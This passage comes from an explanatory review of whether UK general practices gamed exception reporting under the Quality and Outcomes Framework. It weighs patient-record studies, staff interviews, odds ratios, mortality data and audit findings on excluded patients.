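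The exception rate for cancer reviews moved in the opposite direction, rising from 14% to 22% at the practices that left. The local scheme monitored these reviews but did not pay for them, so gaming for money cannot explain the rise. The practices also chose whether to leave. Only seven stayed, so a change at one or two of them could shift that group's average considerably.

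## What patient records and interviews show

Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2015), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes in the UK's primary care*, used individual records from 644 UK practices to examine which patients were excluded and what happened to them afterwards, which practice totals do not show. The records covered 2,460,341 patients who had at least one of 16 conditions in the scheme, such as diabetes or heart failure, between April 2006 and March 2012.

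Each year, between 18.8% and 19.9% of these patients had at least one exclusion code in their notes. That is nearly four times the national exception rate of around 5%, even though the researchers left out the automatic exclusions for recent registration or diagnosis. The national rate is a share of opportunities for care, whereas this figure counts every patient excluded from at least one indicator. If ten patients each have ten indicators, and a practice excludes two of the patients from two indicators each, the national method gives 4% and the patient method gives 20%.

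The national data also drop an exclusion if the patient meets the target, but the code stays in the practice's own records. The researchers used a wider list of codes than the one in the payment rules. About 15% of the exclusions they counted were for a declined flu vaccination, and 5.4% recorded that the patient's asthma had resolved.

### Which patients practices excluded

In 2011–12, 46.2% of patients with heart failure had an exclusion code, compared with 16.5% of those with depression. Excluded patients were older, averaging 61.6 years against 54.5 for the rest. Rates differed less between patients in the most affluent fifth of areas (17.3%) and those in the most deprived fifth (19.7%).

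The number of conditions a patient had mattered far more. The table gives the odds ratios for exclusion relative to patients with only one condition.

| Conditions | Clinical unsuitability | Informed dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Three | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Four or more | 68.7 | 5.2 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio of 68.7 does not mean exclusion was 69 times as likely. If 2% of patients with one condition were coded as unsuitable, the ratio would imply that about 58% of otherwise similar patients with four or more conditions were too, which is 29 times the share.

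Part of the increase would occur even if doctors treated every indicator alike, because patients with more conditions count towards more indicators. If each indicator carried an independent 5% chance of exclusion, a patient with five indicators would have a 23% chance of at least one exclusion and a patient with twenty would have a 64% chance, which gives an odds ratio of about 6. The number of indicators could therefore explain much of the odds ratio of 5.2 for informed dissent. The ratio for unsuitability is much too large to explain this way, but the rules name other illnesses and extreme frailty as grounds for exclusion, so a steep rise would occur even if doctors applied them honestly.

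Kontopantelis and colleagues found that the odds of exclusion for unsuitability also depended on where the practice was, even after adjusting for patients' conditions and the areas they lived in. This pattern is harder to attribute to patients' health. The odds were 84% higher at practices in the middle fifth of areas by deprivation than at those in the most affluent fifth, but only 40% higher in the most deprived fifth. Practices in the poorest areas may have diagnosed fewer of their patients' illnesses, or recorded exclusions less completely. Either way, whether a patient had a code seems to have depended partly on the practice's habits. Those habits could include gaming, though the study could not identify it.

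### Deaths in the following year

Excluded patients were more likely to die in the year after their exclusion. The death rate was 37% higher for patients excluded as unsuitable (hazard ratio 1.37) and 20% higher for those excluded for informed dissent (1.20) than for patients with no exclusion code. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, smoking, deprivation and the 16 conditions.

Doctors may have correctly excluded patients who were near the end of life, and some frail patients may have sensibly refused more tests and drugs. In that case, illness explains both the exclusion and the death. Alternatively, practices may have stopped following up patients once they no longer affected the score, and some of those patients may have died because they missed treatment that would have helped them.

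The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations because they had data on whether patients had a condition but not on how severe it was. If two women of 84 have heart failure and only one is bedridden, she is more likely to be excluded and more likely to die, but the adjustment does not account for this difference. The researchers also tried adjusting for each patient's estimated chance of exclusion, and the hazard ratios rose to 1.67 and 1.35. But they estimated that chance from the same recorded characteristics, so this method has the same limitation. They also counted deaths from any cause, so a patient who declined a flu vaccination and died of cancer counts the same as one who died of flu.

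Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest that patients who refuse the scheme's care, recorded as informed dissent, may tend not to follow medical advice in general. They also cite earlier research that found no link between practices' performance on the indicators and mortality. That makes it less likely that missing the incentivised care could by itself raise the death rate by a fifth within a year.

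The higher death rates among excluded patients are weak evidence about gaming. They suggest that practices were not mainly excluding healthy people, but a practice trying to raise its score would exclude patients who were missing their targets, and many of those would be seriously ill.

Later summaries omit some of this detail. Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, reviewed 14 earlier systematic reviews and gave exception reporting one paragraph. They describe older, poorer and sicker patients as "slightly more likely" to be excluded. This is a fair description of the effect of poverty but is hard to reconcile with the odds ratios for multiple conditions. They list the higher death rate as an unintended consequence of the scheme, although the patient records do not show that exclusion caused any deaths. They conclude that GPs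 could game exclusions and that several reviews noted this, but they do not estimate how often it happened.

### Excluded patients who met the target anyway

For diabetes, Kontopantelis and colleagues also checked whether excluded patients had received the care or reached the target. On average, 48% of patients excluded from an indicator met it in the same year. The share ranged from 8% for drug treatment of early kidney damage to 80% for having a blood pressure reading. For blood sugar, 60% of excluded patients met the looser target and 29% the stricter one.

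These excluded patients counted as successes anyway, so only excluding the other half could have raised a practice's pay. The figure also shows that exclusion often did not end a patient's care. Someone who ignores three invitations to a diabetes review may come in later with a chest infection, and the nurse can take a blood pressure reading then.

The 48% figure does not show how many exclusions were unjustified. A practice that judged a patient too frail for review, or could not get the patient to attend, excluded that patient from every diabetes indicator, including targets the patient could easily meet or had already met as well as those that were out of reach. Some patients who had declined a test may also have changed their minds, on their own or because the practice pressed them. Still, the researchers accept that many successes among patients excluded as clinically unsuitable might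 mean that doctors used that ground too freely.

### What practice staff told interviewers

Records cannot show why a doctor entered an exception code. For *Exception reporting in the quality and outcomes framework*, Campbell, Hannon and Lester (2011) interviewed 24 GPs, 20 practice managers, 13 nurses and nine other staff at 27 UK practices. Most defended exclusions as protection against inappropriate treatment or overtreatment. They described their own practice's exclusions as minimal, and said that the threat of scrutiny from primary care trusts, the local NHS bodies that paid them, kept the numbers low.

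They also described using exclusions to meet targets they would otherwise have missed, particularly near the end of the payment year. One manager described finding the practice short of a target, going back through the patients who had not met it, and asking whether there was a reasonable ground for excluding each one. A GP said that their practice had already reached its blood pressure targets, so nobody had searched for patients on the maximum treatment to exclude.

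Gavin Jamie, a Swindon GP who ran a website of practices' results, described the same routine in *Taking exception* (2011). He wrote that many practices entered exclusion codes in the last couple of months of the year, and generally only if they were below the upper threshold. He complained that some academics had taken this for cheating. His account supports one innocent explanation for part of the difference Gravelle and colleagues measured in Scotland, which is that practices below the threshold searched harder for patients who qualified for exclusion.

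The interviews are good evidence that these searches took place, since staff described them openly and Richardson's monthly figures show the same peak in March. They are much weaker evidence of how many of the resulting exclusions were improper. Staff tended to describe gaming as something other practices did, and only two GPs admitted to occasional improper exclusions of their own. Two out of 24 is a minimum for this group, because people have reason not to admit to conduct that could reduce their income and damage their reputation. The stories about other practices may have been rumours, and several people could have been describing the same practice.

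Even candid doctors may not notice when a target influences their decisions, so asking them about gaming will not uncover that influence. A GP who decides in March that a patient is too frail for another blood pressure drug may sincerely believe it, yet would have tried the drug if the practice had already reached its target.

Interviewees justified some exclusions by saying that the indicator itself was poor, which was not one of the nine permitted grounds. These exclusions don't fit the usual idea of cheating either. A doctor who excludes patients from a depression questionnaire because she thinks it harms them is not doing it chiefly for the money, even though it protects the practice's score.

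Another evaluation, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, combined routine data with interviews of practice and trust staff. Lilian Anekwe reported in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it concluded practices were not using exclusions to game the scheme. It based this partly on the finding that exclusions contributed very little to high scores. Like the low national rates, that finding is evidence only against large-scale gaming.

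### Shared decisions and missed care

In the editorial published alongside the study of patient records, Roland mentions another author's argument that a high exception rate is a mark of quality, because doctors who are good at sharing decisions with patients should have higher rates. The argument is that patients who hear the full benefits and harms of a treatment will decline it more often than patients who are simply told what to take, and a doctor who respects that choice has to record an exclusion. Roland calls this view "somewhat extreme", though he thinks exclusions protect patients from inappropriate treatment.

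The same code can also hide a failure to provide care. In Scotland, informed dissent included patients who had not replied to three invitations. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* points out that many of them could have benefited from a review that the practice and patient never managed to arrange. It found that the odds of exclusion for informed dissent were about twice as high at practices in the most deprived communities as at those in the least deprived. That seems more likely to be because many patients in deprived communities found it harder to attend than because they more often made an informed choice to decline.

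Doran and colleagues found more informed dissent at practices that had missed the maximum payment the year before, which would not be expected if refusals reflected only patients' wishes. Roland also reports that when a local scheme paid GPs extra for meeting higher targets in heart disease and stroke prevention, they met these targets largely by excluding more patients. Some of these exclusions may have been genuine refusals that practices had not previously needed to record. But because the rate changes with the payment rules, it is a poor measure of how well doctors listen to their patients. Comparing rates between practices also will not distinguish patients who refused after a good conversation from those who did not answer letters.

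### Checks against patients' notes

The most direct test would be to read the notes for a sample of exclusions and count how many met the rules. No published audit appears to have done this, although local assessors looked at some notes. According to the trade publication Healthcare Leader, almost every practice had an inspection visit in the scheme's first couple of years. Visits later became less common, and assessments ranged from a paper exercise to an inspection of patient records.

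Martin Hadley-Brown, a GP who had visited practices in Norfolk as an assessor, described the checks in *QOF: When to make an exception* (2009). Assessors compared practices' claims with clinical notes, and he wrote that exclusions were a significant area where doubts often arose. His colleagues would not accept, for instance, that a practice could exclude nursing-home residents from blood pressure checks because it was hard to arrange visits to them. He did not think gaming was prevalent, but he gave no figures for how many exclusions failed the check.

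The Audit Commission, then the watchdog for local public spending in England, reviewed the trusts' oversight in 2011. *Patients and taxpayers may be losing out in GP incentive scheme* (2011) explains that the Commission's researchers collated external auditors' findings from 12 trusts. In one trust, practices' exception rates ranged from 2.5% to 15.1%. Digital Health's *QoF regime ‘needs robust audit’* (2011) reports that the review found no evidence of systematic gaming, but that the checking was often poor. One trust visited only the practices that asked for a visit, and some trusts thought visits were meant to help practices maximise their income. Most used local GPs as assessors. Some trusts worried that practices were excluding all the residents of a nursing home, whatever their clinical condition. Because oversight was so uneven, the lack of evidence of gaming is only mildly reassuring.

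An auditor who read the notes could check a claim of "maximum tolerated dose" against the patient's prescriptions, and would have reason to doubt it if the patient had only ever taken a low dose of one drug and had never reported side effects. But Jamie describes how it had become less clear what counted as the maximum. National guidance discouraged the routine use of more expensive cholesterol drugs for patients already taking 80 mg of simvastatin, so a patient could be at the maximum the NHS would normally pay for without being at the maximum they could tolerate.
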